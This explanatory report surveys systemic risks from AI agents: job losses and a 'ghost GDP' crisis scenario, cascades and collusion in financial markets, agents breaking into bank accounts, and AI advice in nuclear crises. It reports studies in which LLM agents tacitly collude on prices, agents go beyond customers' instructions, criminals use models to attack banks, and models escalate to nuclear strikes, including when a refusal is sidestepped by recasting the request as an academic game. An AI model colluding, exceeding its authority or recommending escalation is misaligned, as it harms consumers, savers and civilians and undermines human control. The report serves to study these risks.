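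The latest official US figures are hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier, and The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years.

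One explanation is that the workforce is shrinking, with 178,000 people leaving it in November alone. Because of retirements and a crackdown on immigration, the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. Unemployment can therefore stay low with very little hiring, which hurts people looking for their first job but not those who already have one. The Straits Times describes young Americans as "virtually" locked out of the labour market. People out of work for at least 27 weeks make up 28% of the unemployed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026).

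AI has also created jobs, mostly for people who build things. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after cutting jobs the year before. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of this to data centres. Many of these jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

Amodei's 2025 forecast has until 2030 to come true. So far there is no sign of 10% unemployment, and employment among the youngest workers in exposed occupations has fallen by 11%, far less than the forecast loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

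### From lost wages to a wider crisis

In February 2026, the financial research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story about how job losses could bring down the economy. The firm calls it a scenario rather than a prediction. It takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of US shares has fallen by 38%.

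*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a scenario in which agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. In this scenario, firms spend the money they save on wages on more computing power for AI, which leads to more layoffs. The dismissed workers spend less, so other firms lose sales and try to cut costs too. Citrini Research calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households.

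How much spending falls depends on who receives the money that workers lose, and what they do with it. Let T be the income that moves from wages to profits, w the share of it that workers would have spent, k the share that owners spend, and I and G any extra investment and government spending. Total demand then changes by

(k − w) × T + I + G

Suppose, for illustration, that $100 billion of income moves from workers, who would have spent 90% of it, to owners, who spend 40%. Households then buy $50 billion less. Total demand holds up if firms invest another $50 billion or the government spends it. In Citrini's scenario, firms invest their savings in computing power, so this step alone would not cause a collapse. But a restaurant near an insurance company's closed office would still lose customers, because the new spending goes to data centres.

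Debt makes the story more dangerous, because a mortgage depends on the wages of one household, whatever the country as a whole earns. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, much of it borrowed by well-paid people whom lenders consider safe. If 5% of that debt went into default and lenders recovered 70% of it, they would lose about $195 billion. The loss grows if many owners have to sell in the same cities at once, because falling prices mean that lenders recover less from each house. (Agents that trade with one another could speed up such a sell-off, but it can happen without them.)

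Company debt could also be at risk. Investment funds have lent billions to software companies, counting on customers to renew their subscriptions. If customers can have coding agents build the same software, some of these companies will default. The working paper *Modeling ghost GDP* estimates such losses across household debt, company debt, shares, pensions, insurance and public finances. It finds $15 to 18 trillion at risk in its mildest scenario, which has no net job losses, and $62 to 72 trillion in its most severe. Such totals can easily count one loss twice, because a pension fund loses money largely when its shares fall.

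Governments would have less money just as more people needed help. The US government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which people pay mainly on their wages. It could tax profits more heavily, but Congress would have to agree on how, and firms would lobby against it.

Job losses could make that agreement harder by making voters angrier. Voters can turn on a government well before unemployment reaches 10%. It was about 4% in November 2026, when the Republicans lost Congress partly because of the cost of living. Amodei believes that public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. People whose work is no longer needed may also lose the political influence they had because they could refuse to work.

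### The economists' replies

The memo alarmed investors, but many economists and commentators rejected it. Barro's *Good Things Are Good* argues that it makes little sense for too much productivity to cause a crash. Citadel Securities argues that output cannot keep booming while total spending collapses, because a country's output by definition equals what households, firms, governments and foreigners spend on it.

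This rules out the most extreme form of ghost GDP but does not settle who gets the income. Lichtenberg reports a more modest version of the scenario, based on what the economic historian Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, and many people were poor even though the national accounts balanced.

Citadel Securities also notes that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by the early 21st century. He was right that productivity would rise greatly, but people mostly used the gains to consume more rather than work less. They may do the same this time. Whether that protects jobs depends on who does the extra work. Spending the money saved on massages and restaurant meals creates jobs for other people, but spending it on more software may only create work for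 agents.

Citadel Securities says a lasting slump would happen only if AI adoption sped up sharply, AI replaced nearly all human labour, governments did nothing, new investment was negligible, and computing power grew without limit. These conditions are very unlikely to occur together. But a financial crisis seems possible without all of them. In the recession that began in 2007, US unemployment reached 10% because enough borrowers defaulted at once.

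The Federal Reserve could also respond by cutting interest rates. In December 2026, investors expected it to raise its main rate to about 4.1% because inflation was too high, which would leave it about four percentage points to cut if spending collapsed. Lower rates would help firms and borrowers, but they would not make a firm prefer a bookkeeper to a cheaper agent.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents scenarios based on work by Korinek and colleagues. In these scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, and wages are flat or rise depending on the industry. Knowledge workers lose wages and job prospects only when growth is faster than anything in economic history. The worst job losses therefore occur in a society far richer than today's, where the problem is sharing the wealth. This seems more coherent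 than Citrini's version, because agents good enough to replace most office workers would also produce a great deal. But a tax to share that wealth would not help a family that misses its mortgage payments this year if Congress takes three years to pass it.

### When a slump counts as a catastrophe

If a catastrophe must take years to recover from, the severe US recession of 2007 to 2009 is a borderline case. Unemployment rose from 5% to 10% and did not return to 5% until 2015, and many families never recovered what they had lost. But about nine in ten workers had jobs even at the worst point, the government kept paying benefits, and most of the country's institutions worked as before. Greece did suffer a catastrophe by this definition. Its economy shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment reached nearly 28% in 2013 and was still above 10% a decade later.

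After an ordinary recession, employers hire again once customers return. If agents have permanently reduced the demand for labour, firms will run more agents instead. With the monthly rate of job loss (s) back at 1.5% but the rate at which unemployed people find work (f) still only 5%, unemployment is 23% and the average search takes 20 months. Official unemployment might be lower than this if people stopped searching, so the share of adults with jobs would be a more reliable warning.

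Even that need not be a catastrophe if the country is rich and shares its income. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework released with Amodei's essay of the same name, recommends responses to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an "unprecedented" level. Amodei suggests insurance that covers part of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who keep their staff. If the demand for labour falls for good, he favours long-term income support, which could be funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has a Concept of a Plan*, the company has pledged $350 million to help work through solutions, which is enough to study the problem but not to support the people it affects.

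In 2020, the US government began sending money to most households within weeks of passing a law, so a rich state can act fast when its politicians agree. They agreed partly because everyone expected the emergency to end. Poorer countries may not be able to respond this way. The Philippines earns a good part of its foreign income from call centres and other office work for companies abroad. If those companies switched to agents, Filipinos would lose the wages, and the profits would go to firms that their government can hardly tax. A catastrophe is easier to imagine in a country like that than in the United States.

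Recovery would also get harder with time. A firm that hires no junior accountants for ten years will end up with few senior ones. If the agents then turn out to make serious mistakes, or become too expensive, the firm cannot simply go back to having people do the work.

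## Many agents acting at once in markets and payments

Agents that trade shares or move bank deposits could do damage within minutes. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that such agents could move deposits and investments too quickly for banks and regulators to respond. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank thinks this could happen even if every agent does what its owner intends.

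### Correlated failure, contagion and collusion

Suppose ten banks each use an agent to decide when to send payments to other banks. In a correlated failure, many agents fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, data or rules. All ten agents might run on the same model, misread the same notice from the central bank and hold back their payments. In contagion, one failure causes the next. If one agent holds back its payments, a second bank that was counting on the money might run short, and its agent might then hold back payments too. In collusion, agents come to cooperate at other people's expense. The ten agents might find that they all earn more if they all charge high fees.

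In contagion, switching off the first agent in time would have saved the other nine banks, whereas in correlated failure they would have failed anyway. Collusion involves no failure, and the banks may be pleased with the results.

The cause of higher profit margins at some German petrol stations is harder to identify. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied stations that had apparently started to set prices with software. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. The programs more likely learned not to undercut one another than shared a flaw, such as overestimating what drivers would pay. A shared flaw would have made this a correlated failure, but it should have raised prices at once, and margins took about a year to rise.

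Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count the German case as collusion. They classify multi-agent failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but interfere with each other. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to compromise. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues see behind these failures. Agents may know different things or be unable to trust one another's promises. Competition may favour the wrong kinds of agent, and a group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has. Groups of agents also give attackers new opportunities. The other two factors are network effects, which come from how agents are connected, and destabilising dynamics, in which agents' reactions to one another form a feedback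 loop.

Correlated failure belongs under network effects, which include the risks of using many similar agents. It is not one of the three failure modes, because agents can make the same mistake without interacting. Falling prices that cause more selling are an example of destabilising dynamics.

### How a fall in prices can feed itself

Suppose a share price falls by 1% for some outside reason. The fall triggers selling that lowers the price by a further k%, this second fall triggers more selling, and so on. The total fall, in per cent, is

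1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The price falls by 2% in total if k is 0.5 and by 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the cascade does not stop on its own.

The value of k depends on how many traders sell when the price drops and how many buy. Let S be the value of the shares that traders sell after each 1% fall, B the value that others buy because the price is lower, and λ the percentage by which each extra million dollars of selling lowers the price. Then

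k = λ × (S − B)

The table assumes that λ is 0.01 and counts the original 1% fall as the first round.

| Sold after each 1% fall | Bought after each 1% fall | k | Fall after 5 rounds | Fall after 10 rounds | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $30 million | 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 0.9 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| $105 million | $5 million | 1.0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | No natural stop |
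| $110 million | None | 1.1 | 6.1% | 15.9% | No natural stop |

Total trading is the same in every row. If funds that would have bought $20 million of cheap shares switch to the sellers' model and sell instead, the total fall grows from 2% to 10%. The Bank of England similarly warned in its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms with advanced AI trading strategies could take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress.

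The formula leaves out time. Ten rounds might take human traders several days, and some would change their minds in that time, while agents could finish them in seconds. The formula also treats k as fixed, but k can fall when the price gets low enough to attract new buyers, which is how real cascades usually end. It can also rise as the price falls, if lenders demand their money back and force investors to sell.

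A larger first shock makes the effects that follow proportionally larger. In August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets remain vulnerable to a disorderly correction. The first shock could come from something unrelated to trading agents, such as a war or mortgage defaults after widespread job losses.

### What ended the failures of 2010 and 2012

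The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when investors were already nervous. An investment company's program started to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows share prices. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold even faster. Many other firms' systems then automatically stopped trading because prices were moving so much, which left hardly any buyers.

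A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the futures began to recover. Some shares kept falling for several minutes and sold for as little as a cent. Most prices were back near their earlier level within about half an hour, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old program, which the new settings accidentally switched on. The old program kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but those then ran the old program too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million.

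Knight's losses ended only when its staff shut the system down. There was no market-wide halt, because the market as a whole was working. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the affected shares, and Knight needed a rescue within days.

The flash crash combined contagion with correlated rules, and a short pause was enough to stop it because buyers had time to notice that the shares were cheap. Knight suffered a malfunction that other firms did not share. A similar fault in an agent used by a hundred firms would be much more dangerous, since their combined trades could start a cascade. But the IMF thinks future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information, Ambey reports in *IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption*.

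### Experiments with language-model agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level, and they wrote about avoiding price wars in their plans. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which stayed lower when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales.

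*Institutional AI* tests ways to prevent collusion in a market where agents choose how much to produce. Such agents collude by producing less, which drives up the price. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in about half the runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties it had announced in advance, severe collusion occurred in fewer than one run in ten.

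In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market. He told some agents to look for undervalued shares, some to follow price trends, and others to quote both buying and selling prices. The agents followed their instructions consistently, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. Lopez-Lira concluded that instructions can make agents behave alike and so affect the market's stability. A popular set of instructions could raise k in the cascade even if the firms using it have never heard of one another.

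Some evidence also suggests that agents can handle payments sensibly. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an IMF note that gives its authors' views, describes a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The study found that generative AI could manage a bank's cash without special training, by keeping money in reserve, sending urgent payments first and weighing the cost of delays.

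These markets are much simpler than real ones, with few participants and no regulators who might prosecute them. The experiments show that agents can learn to collude without talking, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens or how large a real cascade would be. The Bank of England is trying to find out more through Project Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

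### How far agents may move money in late 2026

Most agents in finance still advise people rather than act alone. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could take restricted actions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. Business Quarter reports that the Bank considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited.

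Higher adoption figures can be misleading because they may include pilots. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were using agents, but more than half of these were only running pilots. Seers (2026) quotes the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden as saying that firms mostly use autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly.

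Shoppers can already buy things through OpenAI's and Google's assistants. In most such services, the agent finds the product and the customer approves the final payment, according to a South Korean report, *AI 동시 결제에 금융망 과부하 우려…유동성 압박 가능성* (이, 2026). Amazon's "Buy for Me" assistant goes further and completes purchases on other companies' websites.

Some customers give agents more access than their banks allow. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that leading US banks found unapproved agents inside accounts, and that some of these agents had gone beyond their instructions. The agents usually get in because customers hand over their passwords. Banks find it hard to tell a customer's agent from a rogue one, and several now block outside agents or let them read balances but not move money. Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent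 dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation* notes that there are still few documented cases of AI causing financial disasters.

Even correct payments could strain a bank if they all came at once. Suppose a bank's customers pay out and receive $100 million a day. If both are spread evenly over the day, the incoming money covers most of the outgoing payments and the bank needs little cash in hand. If the customers' agents all pay at nine in the morning and the income arrives in the afternoon, the bank needs $100 million at nine. If it doesn't have the money, it delays payments that other banks were counting on, so the agents' correlated behaviour can spread the shortage to those banks.

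### Rules made in advance

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. A game in which agents trade worthless tokens is nearly impermeable, while a market in which they trade shares for people's pension funds is highly permeable. Tomasev and colleagues think a highly permeable agent economy is on course to arise without anyone planning it.

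Some researchers want people to design markets for AI agents deliberately and put guardrails in place early, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. They suggest auctions in which each person's agent starts with the same budget, so that people with better agents or more money do not get everything. They also propose markets that direct agents towards shared goals, and systems that verify an agent's identity and hold someone responsible for what it does. However, a barrier strong enough to contain a crash would also reduce the market's value, because agents could not spend real money on things people need, such as groceries.

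Davidovic and Tourpe propose a barrier between an agent's decision to buy and the payment itself. A customer might ask an agent to buy a new book at the best price. The agent searches and writes a payment order, then a program with fixed rules checks the order against a signed mandate, such as "books only, up to $30". An ordinary payment system moves the money only if the order passes. This check would stop an agent that misreads its task and tries to buy a car, but it would not prevent a hundred thousand agents from placing permitted orders in the same second. Davidovic and Tourpe accept that the risk shifts from individual payments to the behaviour of the whole system.

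The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 recommended practices in October. Its consultation had suggested human approval for transactions above certain amounts, but the final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also withdrew an earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its new warning that agents "do not reason like humans". The practices are not binding, and most concern what happens inside one firm, but a cascade can start even when every firm's agents are working properly.

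### Reports of agents breaking into banks

Several reports from autumn 2026 describe agents breaking into banks, but none establishes that agents have stopped a bank from functioning.

The largest number, 400 targets, comes from the security startup Straiker, which found that the criminal group CyberCartel had used Claude, Grok and the Chinese model Kimi against Latin American banks and payment apps. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the group stole data from more than 400 institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that 400 is the number of targets, not confirmed breaches, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. Straiker found a database with thousands of stolen records, and Anthropic cut off the group's access,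 so the campaign was probably real.

The breaches at South Korean banks are much better documented than AI's role in them. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* reports that they affected at least 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, 99 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that the hackers had used AI models, but the police are still investigating.

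The weakest claim comes from n0n, a ransomware group that makes money from extortion and so has an obvious reason to exaggerate. In November it announced that it had stolen data from two credit card companies and a large bank. The bank denied that n0n had attacked it and blamed a recent outage on a software bug, according to the National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents*. One card company said the attackers had not obtained payment card data.

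These cases fit a wider pattern in which agents help criminals steal more data from more victims. According to the trade body UK Finance, the Bank of England found in July that tests did not yet show AI models reliably breaking into well-defended targets, but stronger models have come out since. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank describes cyber and operational risks as a growing threat to financial stability, partly because many financial firms depend on the same technology and providers. An attack on one of those providers could cause failures at many banks at once, even if the attacker broke into none of them.

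### Whether halts, limits and refunds are enough

Finance already has safeguards that most other uses of agents lack. Exchanges can halt trading, firms can limit what a program may spend, and banks can sometimes reverse a mistaken payment. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading halt was enough for prices to start recovering.

In the table's last row, a halt after five rounds limits the fall to about 6%, but the cascade resumes unless k has dropped below 1 by the time trading reopens. In 2010, k dropped because traders with different views had time to look at the prices. If most of them had asked the same model what to do, they might have got the same answer. Halts can also cause selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the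 authorities suspended the rule within a week.

A halt also needs someone with the power to order it. An exchange has this power over its own market, but nobody has it over all cryptocurrency trading, or over two armed forces whose systems react to each other. Breeden has suggested studying guardrails that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the idea of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals, in remarks quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that existing kill switches rely on regulated firms and central control, which may be missing when agents work across many platforms. A badly designed switch would also give attackers a way to shut down payments.

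Spending limits work well against a repeat of Knight Capital's accident, but they restrict each agent separately. A million agents limited to $500 a day each can still move $500 million in a minute. Requiring human approval for large payments slows this down, but Davidovic and Tourpe warn that the delay can leave other banks short of cash.

Refunds help least with large failures. A shop can refund a customer whose agent bought the wrong shoes, but transfers between banks are usually final. US customers who gave an agent their password are unlikely to recover money it loses, according to Journal de l'économie, and any money they do recover comes at someone else's expense.

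Bank deposits are the most worrying gap, because the usual trading safeguards do not cover them. In March 2023, without the help of AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Many savers at other banks leave their money where it is because moving it is a nuisance, and an agent allowed to look for the safest or best-paying account would remove that obstacle. If millions of agents interpreted a rumour the same way, a bank could lose most of its cash before its managers could respond.

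The US government stopped the panic of 2023 from spreading by guaranteeing all deposits at the failed bank. A government can do this for several large banks at once only if investors trust it to pay. In its November report, the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to future shocks. A flash crash can end the same day, but a run that governments could not stop might do damage that takes years to repair. Agents are unlikely to cause such a run soon because so few financial firms give them broad autonomy, but savers could give their own agents that autonomy much faster than banks change their rules.

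## AI advice in a military crisis

An AI adviser could make war more likely without controlling any weapon, because leaders may act on its recommendations. Governments have begun to use AI to sort intelligence, predict an opponent's next step and draw up options. In a military crisis, each side has to guess the reasons for the other's moves, and nobody can order both sides to pause the way an exchange can halt trading when programs drive prices down.

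### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a step by one side that makes a conflict more violent or raises its stakes. Suppose countries A and B both claim an island. Escalation is deliberate if A's government orders a missile strike on one of B's airbases, hoping that B will withdraw. It is accidental if A never meant to take the step, for example if a missile aimed at a drone hits a passenger ferry. It is inadvertent if A acts on purpose but doesn't realise that B will see the act as an escalation. For example, A might jam a radar to protect its own aircraft, unaware that B also needs it to detect nuclear missiles. B's generals could then mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack.

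An AI adviser could recommend striking an airbase, or fail to mention that a radar has a second purpose. Accidents depend more on weapons and crews than on advice, but an adviser could make one worse. For example, if country A hit a ferry by accident, an adviser could tell country B's leaders that A probably did it on purpose.

Launching missiles in response to a false alarm does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The leader orders the launch deliberately but mistakenly believes he is responding to an attack.

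### Bias, deference and lost time

AI advice is biased towards escalation if it favours force more often than the facts justify. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this bias may arise because language models learn from the work of international relations scholars, who write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. Nobody has tested this explanation.

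Biased advice does harm mainly when leaders follow it. A crisis produces far more information than a cabinet can read, and Rivera and colleagues expect that leaders could come to carry out an AI's proposals with little thought. The AI would then in effect be in charge. Psychologists use the term automation bias for trusting a machine's output too much, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists it among the main dangers that AI would pose even if it turned out to be a fairly normal technology.

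People can also make mistakes by disregarding a machine. In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, with only a few minutes to decide, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

AI can affect how long leaders have. If missiles will land W minutes after the first warning, officers need a minutes to assess the warning, and carrying out an order takes c minutes, then a leader can think for

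W − a − c

minutes. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If assessment takes 10 minutes and carrying out the order takes 5, the leader has 15 minutes. An AI system that assesses the warning in 2 minutes gives him 23. But if the other side can strike in 15 minutes, for example from a submarine, he has no time at all without the AI and 8 minutes with it. (Only the 30 minutes is a real figure.) So AI can give a leader more time, but an opponent who gets faster may take that time away again and leave him dependent on the AI. He then has less chance to notice any bias in its advice.

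Time also matters in slower crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade after several days of argument. If Soviet forces had been able to plan and start an operation within an hour, he might not have dared to wait that long.

### Simulated crises

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models govern eight imaginary countries. In each run, the same model governed all eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Scores for these actions ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with violence scored at 28.

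All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict. In that setting, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Scores in some runs jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern.

Nuclear attacks made up roughly 0.1 to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. But they made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Its explanation for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training therefore seems to make nuclear attacks much less likely, but a government that trains its own model could leave it out.

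*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis between two superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's population centres.

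By Payne's count, tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, were used in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. The 95% may be too high, because it seems to include every choice above a certain level of severity, and two of those options are threats rather than attacks. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated the lesser actions it had chosen.

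These accidents made a move one to three steps more severe, and each move from nuclear threats upwards had a 5 to 15% chance of one. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident, so the opponent could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. At 10% per move, a side that makes ten such moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture. No model ever chose one, although a losing model might reduce its violence. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

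GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold once in six games and lost all four of its games against other models. In the games with a deadline, the side with more territory at a fixed turn won. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in all eight of these games and won six. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces.

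A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. But Payne's scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the situation. In one scenario, both sides learn that whoever strikes first will probably survive and whoever hesitates faces annihilation. A model might choose nuclear weapons in that scenario even without a deadline.

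*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of having them play games, and its results were very different. For the part of the test about escalation, experts wrote 76 crises with real nuclear-armed states in the leading role. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model.

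These results are closer than they seem, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, then

1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 45%

of games would include it. To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. Payne's models were still several times more willing to use nuclear weapons, but not fifty times. An adviser that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could become dangerous if leaders consulted it thirty times in one crisis, though they would have to follow the advice only once for disaster to strike.

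### Models and human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024), a Stanford-led study, compared how language models and 214 people who had worked in or studied national security responded to a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia boats have gathered around a group of US warships. After the teams choose their first response, an AI-enabled US weapon misfires and kills some of the Chinese crews, and the teams have to respond again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in separate games.

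Of the 21 possible actions over the two rounds, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets.

Instructions can backfire. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when they included the president's orders, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order.

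Teams of human experts that began with de-escalation still had a 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second round, compared with 73 to 86% for the models. The human figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, so the gap between the human teams and GPT-4 may be due to chance.

The clearest difference between the teams was that the simulated advisers made short statements and almost always agreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. A leader who asked such a model for a range of opinions would therefore get the same opinion repeatedly. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the disagreement among Kennedy's advisers was a large part of their value.

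All three models are old, and newer ones may well produce better arguments. The study is decent evidence that an AI system can resemble experts on average but differ from them on the decisions that matter most.

### From the game to the cabinet room

Because nobody dies in a wargame, a human player may order a nuclear strike out of curiosity, and a model may treat the exercise as a puzzle to win. Payne's rules also reward escalation, because the side that takes the more severe step usually gains territory. Threats against cities have little effect until someone has used a nuclear weapon.

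The game's lack of real stakes matters less for models than for people. A president in a real crisis is afraid for his family and his country, and Payne suggests that such fear may be part of why no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945. An AI adviser would probably have no such fear even in a real crisis, and would mostly see the same kind of text as in the game. But some models can tell when they are being tested, so their advice could still be better or worse in a real crisis.

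*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can affect a model's advice. In the study, nine models advised a nuclear power on whether to destroy an opponent who could not retaliate. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented it as a move in an academic game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English, although its side was already certain to win, and in none of the runs in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English added no information about the crisis but raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Five other models launched in nearly every condition.

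The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. The rates of 40% and 93% are therefore not reliable estimates of how often a defence ministry's AI adviser would recommend a strike. However, ministries also have to write prompts, and in a crisis they will probably write about winning and how little time is left. If small changes in wording can shift a model's advice from restraint to a nuclear strike, that sensitivity is itself a danger, though better wording could also make an adviser more restrained.

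Payne answers the worry about prompts by noting that his three models behaved very differently with the same rules and stories, so the prompts cannot explain everything. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the choice of model matters as well. A minister who asked the same model the same question again might also get different advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions.

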